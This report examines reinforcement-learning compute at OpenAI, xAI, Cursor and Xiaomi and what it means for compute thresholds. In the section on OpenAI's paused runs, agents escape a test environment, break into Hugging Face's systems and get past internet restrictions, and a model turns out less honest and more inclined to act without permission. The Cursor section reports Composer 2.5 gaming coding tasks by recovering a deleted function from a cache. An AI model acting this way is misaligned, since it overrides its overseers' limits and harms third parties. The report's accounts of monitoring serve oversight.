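pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one of the team's 16,000-hour experiments, B was about 2. With that value, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. A ninefold increase in compute therefore produces most of the gain, and the next tenfold increase adds very little.

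For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unstable beginning, and the curve closely predicted results over the next 50,000. The method also worked for Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

The ceiling depends on the method. In an early version of the recipe, using higher numerical precision in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the compute.

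These results support both sides of the dispute. Epoch AI had cited them because ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, so a law derived from o1's slope may be of little use for predicting later models. But every curve flattens if the model and its tasks stay the same. To keep improving, a developer then has to add new tasks, allow longer answers or use a larger model, and most of these increase the compute each rollout needs.

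The results also suggest that a developer could keep a programme small by testing candidate methods in short runs, extrapolating, and putting only the best one through a long run. Even so, Khatri and colleagues' longest run used at most a quarter of their GPU-hours. Their purpose was to compare methods, so a company that started from their recipe would presumably need fewer experiments. It is less certain that the curve would hold for agents, because the team tested mathematics and some code and left tasks with many turns and tool use to future work.

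### The runs OpenAI paused in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI treated its reinforcement-learning runs as large and risky enough to announce when it paused them. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It added that "our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

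Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August under new security requirements. This is almost certainly the same run, although the wording differs slightly. OpenAI said the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so they did not produce the model it released on 3 September. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

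OpenAI gave no figure in either post for the run's compute, number of chips, cost or planned duration. "Largest planned" compares it only with OpenAI's other reinforcement-learning runs and does not show whether it was larger than a pre-training run.

The only compute figure in the August post is for monitoring. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, though this varies widely between workloads. If rollouts take 50–70% of a run's GPU-hours, as in the systems described earlier, monitoring would add about 10–14% to the run's compute. Monitoring is another item that a developer could include in its compute count or leave out.

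Axios's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs is for Astra itself, but Axios doesn't give a duration or a breakdown by training stage. In about an hour, 100,000 GPUs could supply the compute for ScaleRL's longest run. In 30 days they could supply 72 million GPU-hours, nearly 500 times what DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3. Reinforcement learning would account for 3.6 million GPU-hours if it took 5% of that total, or 36 million if it took half. OpenAI has not disclosed anything that narrows this range.

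A second pause followed in September. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Separately, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had been less honest with users than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI hopes to produce later GPT-6 models through further reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it does, a ratio calculated from the final run alone will leave out the compute used in the failed attempt.

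On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

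OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, as noted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Among other things, OpenAI recommends that developers store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. These records could help an inspector check a declared run, but they would not reveal an undeclared one.

By November some of this had become OpenAI's practice. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, even though this slowed releases. At the end of the month it proposed industry-wide limits, saying its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on how reliably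 a developer can monitor its model. OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

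## Grok 4 and the claim of parity with pre-training

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a much bolder claim than OpenAI about the size of its reinforcement learning. When it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it indicated that the model had received about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, released six months earlier, the share was about 5%.

### What xAI claimed

xAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it used Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". This could mean equal GPU-hours, equal FLOP, or just a run on as many chips as developers use for pre-training. The opening slide of the launch livestream seemed to show equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training, but didn't specify whether this meant GPU-hours or FLOP. The announcement's chart of accuracy against compute has no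 unit on its horizontal axis, which is labelled only "Compute".

xAI also claimed a tenfold increase, and its staff described this in several ways. In the announcement, the run used over ten times as much compute "than had been used previously", which could refer to xAI or to the whole industry. The Information took the comparison to be with the reinforcement learning for Grok 3, xAI's previous model. But co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as any rival model, as Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports. The comparison with Grok 3 is more credible, because xAI knows its own figures and its main rivals don't publish theirs.

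Musk went further and claimed that Grok 4 had ten times as much training overall as Grok 3, and a hundred times as much as Grok 2. This doesn't fit the slide, which seemed to give Grok 3 and Grok 4 the same amount of pre-training. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, and Grok 4's used as much as its pre-training, total compute rose from 1.1 to 2.0 times the pre-training amount, an increase of about 1.8 times. Only the reinforcement learning can have grown tenfold. Even a tenth of pre-training would be about twice R1's share.

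xAI also credited new infrastructure and algorithms with making its training six times as compute-efficient. If the tenfold increase included this gain, the increase in compute could have been as small as 1.7 times. The more natural reading is that xAI used ten times the compute and also used it more efficiently, but xAI has not published the figures needed to settle this.

Some of the reinforcement learning was agent training. xAI trained Grok 4 to use tools such as a code interpreter and a web browser, whereas Grok 3 had no specific training with them. A podcast copy of the livestream, *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), includes results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. As training compute increased, accuracy without tools rose from under 10% to about 25%, and a single agent with tools solved about 40%. xAI did not report how much of the compute went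 to training with tools, so the parity claim covers all of Grok 4's reinforcement learning.

The presenters also described the supply of suitable problems as a limit, in addition to compute. Each problem has to be hard for the model and have an answer that can be checked reliably, and fewer problems are hard enough as the model improves. xAI said it had expanded its set of checkable problems well beyond mathematics and code to keep the run going.

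### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI estimates that the whole of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. This is the most detailed outside estimate available.

The electricity figure comes from multiplying the GPU-hours by the power each chip needs. An H100 of the type Epoch AI assumes draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to include other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak:

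246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways. One used rental prices of $1.90–2.20 per H100-hour. The other took the share of the chips' purchase price used up during training and added electricity at 8–20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both gave a median of $490 million. The agreement suggests that about $2 is a reasonable price for an H100-hour, but it doesn't support the estimated number of hours, because both calculations use that number as an input. Electricity accounts for only $25–62 million of the cost.

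The estimate of 246 million hours therefore matters most. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumed a scale-up for Grok 4. It notes that its figures rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and that the uncertainty is significant. Using the estimate to confirm xAI's scale-up would be circular, because if xAI exaggerated, the estimate is probably too high as well.

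The estimate can only show whether parity was feasible. If xAI divided the hours equally, each stage took 123 million H100-hours, more than 800 times what DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. A cluster of 200,000 H100s could supply that in 26 days, and nearly five months passed between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. The chips were probably not all busy. According to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, the New York Times reported that the Colossus data centre used less than half its computing capacity in 2025. Even at half capacity, the run would have fitted into the time available.

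### What parity means in each unit

The main objection to the claim is that reinforcement learning may perform far fewer FLOP than pre-training in the same number of GPU-hours. In pre-training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel each time it loads the model's parameters from memory. When a model generates a rollout, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to load the parameters again for every new token. Generating many rollouts at once lets the chip use each load for all of them, but each rollout also needs memory for its own history. This limits how many rollouts fit on the chips and leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

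Suppose Grok 4's pre-training ran at 35% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range, and its reinforcement learning at 10%. With 123 million H100-hours each, and the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the results are:

- pre-training: 123 million × 3600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- reinforcement learning: 123 million × 3600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Reinforcement learning would then have used as many GPU-hours as pre-training but only 29% as many FLOP. To match pre-training's FLOP, it would have needed 3.5 times as many GPU-hours. The table holds pre-training at 123 million H100-hours and 35% utilisation, and varies the utilisation of reinforcement learning.

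| Utilisation of reinforcement learning | Its FLOP relative to pre-training, if GPU-hours are equal | H100-hours it needs for parity in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 215 million |
| 10% | 29% | 431 million |
| 5% | 14% | 861 million |
| 1% | 3% | 4.3 billion |

At 10% utilisation, matching the FLOP used in pre-training would have taken all 200,000 GPUs about 90 days. That would barely fit between the two releases, and it would not fit if Colossus ran at half capacity. If xAI's claim is accurate, it therefore more likely refers to GPU-hours than to FLOP.

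Prices give a rough check on the size of the gap. A model uses about the same number of FLOP to read a token as to write one, but writing occupies the chips for longer, and customers pay more for it. xAI charged $3 per million tokens that Grok 4 read and $15 per million that it wrote, a ratio of five. A year later, the prices for Grok 4.5 were $2 and $6, a ratio of three. If these ratios reflected chip time alone, a stage with only writing would do a fifth to a third as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as one with only reading, a range that includes the 29% in the example. But prices also depend on competition and profit margins, and agent training also involves a lot of reading, which raises utilisation, and waiting for tools, which lowers it.

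There is also a figure for xAI's actual utilisation, though from 2026. The Information reported that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its utilisation had recently been about 11%, according to a person who saw the data in an internal memo. This makes 10% a reasonable assumption for reinforcement learning at xAI but casts doubt on 35% for pre-training. If both stages ran at around 11%, parity in GPU-hours would be close to parity in FLOP, but a single company-wide figure can't show how the stages differed.

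The total number of FLOP is even less certain than the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run at the time. Spread over 246 million H100-hours, that would be 57% of the 16-bit peak rate used above, far higher than Epoch AI's own range for pre-training. But an H100 can do twice as much arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. If the two stages ran at 35% and 10% of the 8-bit peak, they would total 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reasonably close to the estimate. At the same percentages of the 16-bit peak, they would total only 2.0 × 10²⁶. The number format can therefore change the total by a factor of two, but it doesn't change the ratio between the stages if both use the same format.

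### Why inspectors and legal thresholds would see different sizes

A fleet has a limited number of GPU-hours, and a chip running reinforcement learning can't serve customers or train another model at the same time. Inspectors who count occupied chips would therefore find that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. Low utilisation helps them, because a programme that needs a given number of FLOP then takes up more of the fleet.

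Legal thresholds usually count FLOP, so low utilisation makes reinforcement learning count for less against them than its GPU-hours would suggest. On H100s, pre-training at 35% utilisation reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after 80 million GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning at 10% takes 281 million. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated total above that threshold. In the worked example, Grok 4's reinforcement learning would fill a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for 26 days but stay below half the threshold if regulators counted it separately. Adding it to the pre-training would raise total FLOP by 29% and double the GPU-hours.

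This matters most when a developer trains an agent from a base model it already has, because a rule that counts only the FLOP of new training would then count it as a small run. A rule based on GPU-hours would capture more of the run, but would also penalise developers whose software uses chips inefficiently, since the same training could count as two or three times larger at one company than at another.

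### Later Grok models

xAI has not repeated the parity claim for the models it released between July and September 2026. By then it belonged to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026, and it now publishes as SpaceXAI. Its announcements describe longer and harder agent tasks, without total compute figures or ratios.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (8 July 2026) comes closest to indicating scale. SpaceXAI trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, a newer and faster chip than the H100. The reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering, graded by programs and other models. Rollouts could last many hours while the training software kept updating the model from other rollouts. SpaceXAI did not say how long the run lasted, so the number of chips can't be converted into GPU-hours. That number is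 well below the 200,000 GPUs of 2025, but without a duration this doesn't show that the run used less compute.

SpaceXAI developed Grok 4.5 jointly with the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. According to Cursor, the training problems were so hard that frontier models failed at them, and some of the environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor built them with a system of agents. A developer might leave the inference compute those agents used out of its total for reinforcement learning.

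Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5's, then supervised fine-tuning on examples that Grok 4.5 generated, and then reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks. Like Xiaomi's mid-training stage, the supplemental run could count as pre-training or post-training.

Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, had "a longer reinforcement learning run" than Grok 4.6, with more weight on problems that take many hours, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). It also had a new, larger base model. A longer run on a larger model very probably used more compute than Grok 4.6's. But a larger base model usually needs more pre-training too, so the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pre-training compute could have risen or fallen.

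In November, Musk wrote that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and was in reinforcement learning, and that early test results were starting to improve. He added, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, that the company had rewritten from scratch all its software for reinforcement learning and inference. If the new software raises utilisation, SpaceXAI could do more reinforcement learning in the same GPU-hours, and comparing only GPU-hours with Grok 4 would understate the growth in reinforcement-learning compute.

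## Cursor Composer and MiMo-V2.6: training coding agents

Cursor and Xiaomi have published figures on training models that work mainly as coding agents. Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pre-train its base model. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, roughly a tenth to a fifth of what the pre-training would cost at ordinary rental prices. These proportions differ partly because the companies count different things.

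### Composer 1.5

Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, a few months after its first agent model, Composer 1. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled reinforcement learning "20x further on the same pretrained model" and used more compute for post-training than was used to pre-train the base model.

Cursor did not name the base model or give a figure in any unit, so we can't tell from its claim how much compute it used. Exceeding the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.7 million GPU-hours, and exceeding that of Grok 4 would take about 123 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Cursor's later models start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. If Composer 1.5 did too, the lower figure is probably the better guide.

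The two statements allow a rough estimate for Composer 1. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, and it used slightly more compute than pre-training, then Composer 1's reinforcement learning used a twentieth of that, or about 5% of pre-training compute. DeepSeek disclosed about the same share for R1.

The extra compute improved the model moderately. Its score rose from 38.0 to 44.2 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the real coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, and from 40.0 to 47.9 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Some of this gain may be due to changes in method. For example, Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to summarise its progress whenever it ran out of room for more text, and then continue from the summary. This also lets a single rollout run well past the model's length limit, which uses more compute.

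### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose it after comparing it with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cursor tested the models' knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

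Cursor then trained the model in two stages. The first was continued pre-training, in which the model learned to predict text that was mostly code, ending with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The second was reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions.

Continued pre-training can make reinforcement learning more effective. Cursor's team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through an identical reinforcement-learning run. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after the same number of updates. A developer can therefore shift some of the work between the stages, so the compute used for reinforcement learning alone may understate the compute needed to make the agent.

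In Cursor's tests, the two stages together raised the CursorBench score from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, and the Terminal-Bench score from 47.3 to 61.7. During reinforcement learning, both the average result and the best of several attempts improved. The team takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve additional problems, not just to solve more consistently those it could already solve sometimes.

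Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". The 85% includes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor has not published the split. Cursor made this claim only about Composer 2.5, not Composer 2.

The other 15% is probably Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base model's training (85 ÷ 15). The share of Cursor's compute that went to reinforcement learning is unknown.

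| Share of Cursor's own training that was reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning relative to the base model's training |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times |
| 18% | equal |
| 10% | 0.6 times |

Reinforcement learning would have used more compute than the base model's training if it took more than about 18% of Cursor's own compute. That seems likely, because Cursor describes the model mainly in terms of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't follow from the 85% figure.

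If Kimi K2.5 was pre-trained on 15–33 trillion tokens, like the recent open models of similar size discussed so far, its pre-training took about 3–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's additional training took about 1.6–3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 10–30% utilisation, the additional training would take 15–100 million GPU-hours and cost $30–200 million at $2 per GPU-hour. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because Cursor may have meant GPU-hours or money instead of FLOP.

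Much of the increase went into harder tasks. As the model came to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Composer 2.5 sometimes bypassed the intended work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such cases.

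Two features of Cursor's set-up make its training compute harder to count. For Composer 2, a separate company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference that generated the rollouts, on clusters in the United States and Europe. A count of the chips that updated the model would leave those clusters out. Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' sessions. It deploys a version of the model, uses customers' reactions as the reward, and releases an improved version several times a day. The inference that serves a customer also produces the rollout, so the same GPU-hour counts as both serving and training.

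### Agent training without a pre-training run

Cursor did not have to pre-train a model from scratch to make Composer 2 or 2.5. Any developer that starts from an existing base model, whether downloaded or its own, can skip pre-training, which is the stage that compute rules were mainly written to cover. A limit on the size of pre-training runs, the kind that Scher and Thiergart focused on, would have applied to Moonshot's pre-training but not to Cursor's agent training.

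Counting the base model's training would bring Composer under such a rule, but the rule would not distinguish Composer from a passive assistant built on the same base model, Kimi K2.5. A rule that counts only new training avoids this problem, but agent programmes vary greatly in how much compute they use. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 may have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the reporting threshold that *Keep the Future Human* proposes, while other programmes fall far below that threshold.

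*MiMo-V2.6* describes a small training run at Xiaomi. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with about 9 billion parameters, on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo. By the usual formula, this took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 4,000 H100-hours at 30% utilisation. That would cost about $8,000, excluding the cost of generating the tokens. The team then applied reinforcement learning separately in each field, using tasks it has published.

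On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 27.0 to 37.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 52.8. On a shortened version of Xiaomi's own coding test, fine-tuning produced most of the gain, raising the score from 19.5 to 51.6, and reinforcement learning added 8 points. The trained model is a usable agent but far below the frontier, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 89.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its training also required examples from a much stronger agent, which somebody had to train first.

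### What Xiaomi spent on MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi has disclosed more about its agent training than Cursor has. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports that the company showed two runs on a public web page while they were in progress, one for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and one for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The Standard's *Xiaomi's AI models training cost over HK$240,000 per hour* puts their combined cost at up to $31,000 an hour. Xiaomi released the weights on 21 September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that Pro scored highest of any open-weight model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

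The paper that followed in October gives the final costs of reinforcement learning as $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. It doesn't give the chip type or hourly price, but the duration can be estimated from the live page. World Journal's *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程* reports that Pro had cost $890,000 after 43 hours, or about $20,700 an hour. At that rate, Pro's whole run took a little over five days. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have used about 10,000 chips for a total of 1.3 million GPU-hours, nearly nine times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used to train R1 from V3.

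Xiaomi's timeline shows 30 parameter updates. At about 25,000 rollouts per update, the run used about 750,000 rollouts, a seventh as many as R1-Zero's. But a rollout for Pro cost about $3.50, including grading and training, while an R1-Zero attempt cost about 4 cents, mainly because MiMo's agent rollouts were far longer than R1-Zero's answers.

The costs for Pro divide as follows:

| Activity | Share of cost | Amount |
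|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% | $1.14 million |
| Updating the model | 43.5% | $1.13 million |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

Grading takes this much because Xiaomi often uses an agent as the grader. For most of the coding tasks, automated tests first determine which solutions work. If a group contains both successes and failures, the agent then examines all the attempts together, running more tests if needed. It ranks the working solutions by quality, so that better ones get more of the reward, and cancels the reward for any attempt that copied a published fix.

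Xiaomi tested this kind of grading by training Flash with and without it, in smaller runs on coding tasks alone. With the grading, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the pass rate kept rising, whereas without it the agent took more and more turns and a growing number of attempts hit the length limit. The grader may therefore offset part of the compute it uses by keeping attempts shorter.

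### MiMo's ratio to pre-training

Xiaomi has not published the cost of Pro's pre-training, but the 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP it used allow a rough estimate. On H100s at 35% utilisation, pre-training would take about 6.1 million GPU-hours and cost $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At 15% utilisation, it would take 14 million GPU-hours and cost $28 million. On these estimates, the $2.6 million cost of reinforcement learning was between 9% and 21% of the cost of pre-training. The table gives the same calculation for Flash, along with results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

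| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Estimated pre-training cost | $12–28 million | $7–16 million |
| Disclosed reinforcement-learning cost | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | 9–21% | 6–13% |
| DeepSWE score before and after reinforcement learning | 58.4 → 72.6 | 48.7 → 65.7 |

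These percentages are calculated from other figures rather than reported by Xiaomi, and they leave out mid-training. Xiaomi gives no token count or cost for mid-training, which was an important part of making the agent. The previous version, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 when reinforcement learning began, about 39 points higher, and the $2.6 million run added only 14 more. Mid-training and the short fine-tuning stage after it probably account for most of the 39 points, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

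The $2.6 million also seems to leave out the experiments behind the final run. Xiaomi's team compared two reinforcement-learning runs of Pro to decide whether to keep training the router, the part of the model that chooses which parameters to use for each token. The version with a trainable router became badly unbalanced over 20 updates. If those updates were as large as the final run's, they cost about $1.7 million. The team also had agents attempt each coding task four times to check the tests, and had another agent search the environments for ways to cheat until it could find no more. After the main run, Xiaomi used on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models, and didn't publish the cost of that either.

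In FLOP, the ratio is much smaller. Thirty updates of 2.7–3.7 billion tokens each come to 81–111 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.4% of pre-training. Based on Xiaomi's published dimensions, attention over such long rollouts would add around 60%. With discarded rollouts and graders also included, the total would probably be around 1% of pre-training. By this estimate, a run that brought Pro close to the leading models on DeepSWE used less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

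If the run used 1.3 million H100-hours, 3 × 10²² FLOP is about 0.7% of what the chips could have done at peak. This is close to R1-Zero's apparent utilisation and below the 1–10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix. Even the updates, which resemble pre-training more than rollouts do, would have run at just over 1%. Xiaomi may have assumed a price well above $2 per GPU-hour, which would mean fewer GPU-hours and higher utilisation. Its costs may also include time lost to failures. The team had to restart after memory errors, after losing its connection to the grader, and after some chips received over 30 times the average load.

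### Why the two companies' shares differ

Both comparisons use the base model's pre-training as the denominator. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5, so Cursor could use its whole training budget for later stages. Xiaomi had to do its own pre-training, though it may not have repeated all of it for V2.6. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* lists V2.5-Pro with the same total and active parameters as V2.6-Pro, and 27 trillion training tokens. V2.6-Pro was pre-trained on 27 trillion tokens of text, then on 3 trillion that included images and audio.

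The matching numbers suggest that Xiaomi reused the earlier model and added only the last 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. If so, the new pre-training cost $1.2–2.8 million, and the $2.6 million reinforcement-learning run cost between 0.9 and 2.1 times as much. That run would still be small compared with the model's total pre-training, including the tokens used for the earlier model.

The size of the base model matters most for Composer 1.5. A small base model takes little pre-training, so even a modest amount of reinforcement learning can use more compute than pre-training did. Size matters much less for Composer 2.5, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, has nearly the same number of total parameters as MiMo-V2.6-Pro and only about a quarter fewer active ones.

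The companies also count different training stages in the numerator. Cursor's 85% covers continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's $2.6 million covers only reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's figure leaves out mid-training, which corresponds closely to Cursor's continued pre-training. Including it would raise Xiaomi's share, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

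Cursor also has a narrower goal than Xiaomi, which is to make Composer good at software engineering in the tool its customers use. Xiaomi's run gave 68% of its tasks to coding, 13% to visual design, 12% to general tool use, 4% to cybersecurity and 3% to following information in long texts. If costs followed these shares, coding took about $1.8 million. A broader run may still cost a lot in total, since each additional field needs its own tasks and rollouts, but a company that sells a coding tool has more reason to keep training the same skill after the easy gains are gone.

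Even with matching definitions, Cursor probably did much more agent training. The $30–200 million estimated for Composer 2.5 is at least ten times Xiaomi's $2.6 million, and mid-training would have to be very large to close that gap. Composer 2's reinforcement learning may also have run for more updates than MiMo's 30. The Composer 2 paper reports that a faster but less exact method of arithmetic made training fail after roughly a hundred updates, a problem that matters only in runs at least that long. Cursor did not publish its batch size, however, so the number of updates can't be converted into compute.

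Xiaomi's share could also have been higher if the company had continued reinforcement learning for longer. Pro's DeepSWE score was still rising as spending increased, and another five days at the same rate would have doubled the reinforcement-learning cost to $5.2 million, or 18–43% of the estimated pre-training cost.

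## How much research compute goes into finished models

The costs given so far for single models, such as Xiaomi's $2.6 million, mostly leave out the experiments behind them. At the three developers for which Epoch AI has made the comparison using company accounts, the final training runs of released models accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on R&D. Only about $500 million of the R&D money went to the final training runs of released models.

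The $5 billion is based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. The assumption matters little, because a three-year schedule would raise R&D to $6 billion and lower the share spent on final runs from about 10% to 8%. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, but later accounts are consistent with them. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D of every kind in 2024, which is enough to include $5 billion of compute.

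Epoch AI's $500 million estimate covers models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI started this window one quarter into 2024 to capture the models that year's spending had paid for, because developers train a model some months before they release it.

The one-quarter shift matters a great deal because it keeps GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, in the count. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model from about May to September 2024, on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give a cost of about $390 million, which is most of the total for all final runs. Without GPT-4.5, the share would have been closer to 2% than to 10%.

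Reinforcement learning hardly affects the breakdown for 2024, which mostly reflects pre-training and the research around it. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for o1, o3 and related models used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. It estimated that GPT-4o, the larger of the two presumed base models, took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $7 million at 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

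### MiniMax and Z.ai

In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to repeat the calculation for both companies, again with a lag of one quarter.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | Q3 2024 – Q2 2025 |
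| Model releases counted | Q2 2024 – Q1 2025 | 2025 | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share in final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute per dollar of final run | $10.40 | $4.40 | $8.10 |

For each dollar of final run, these companies spent roughly 4 to 10 dollars on R&D compute in all, including the final run itself.

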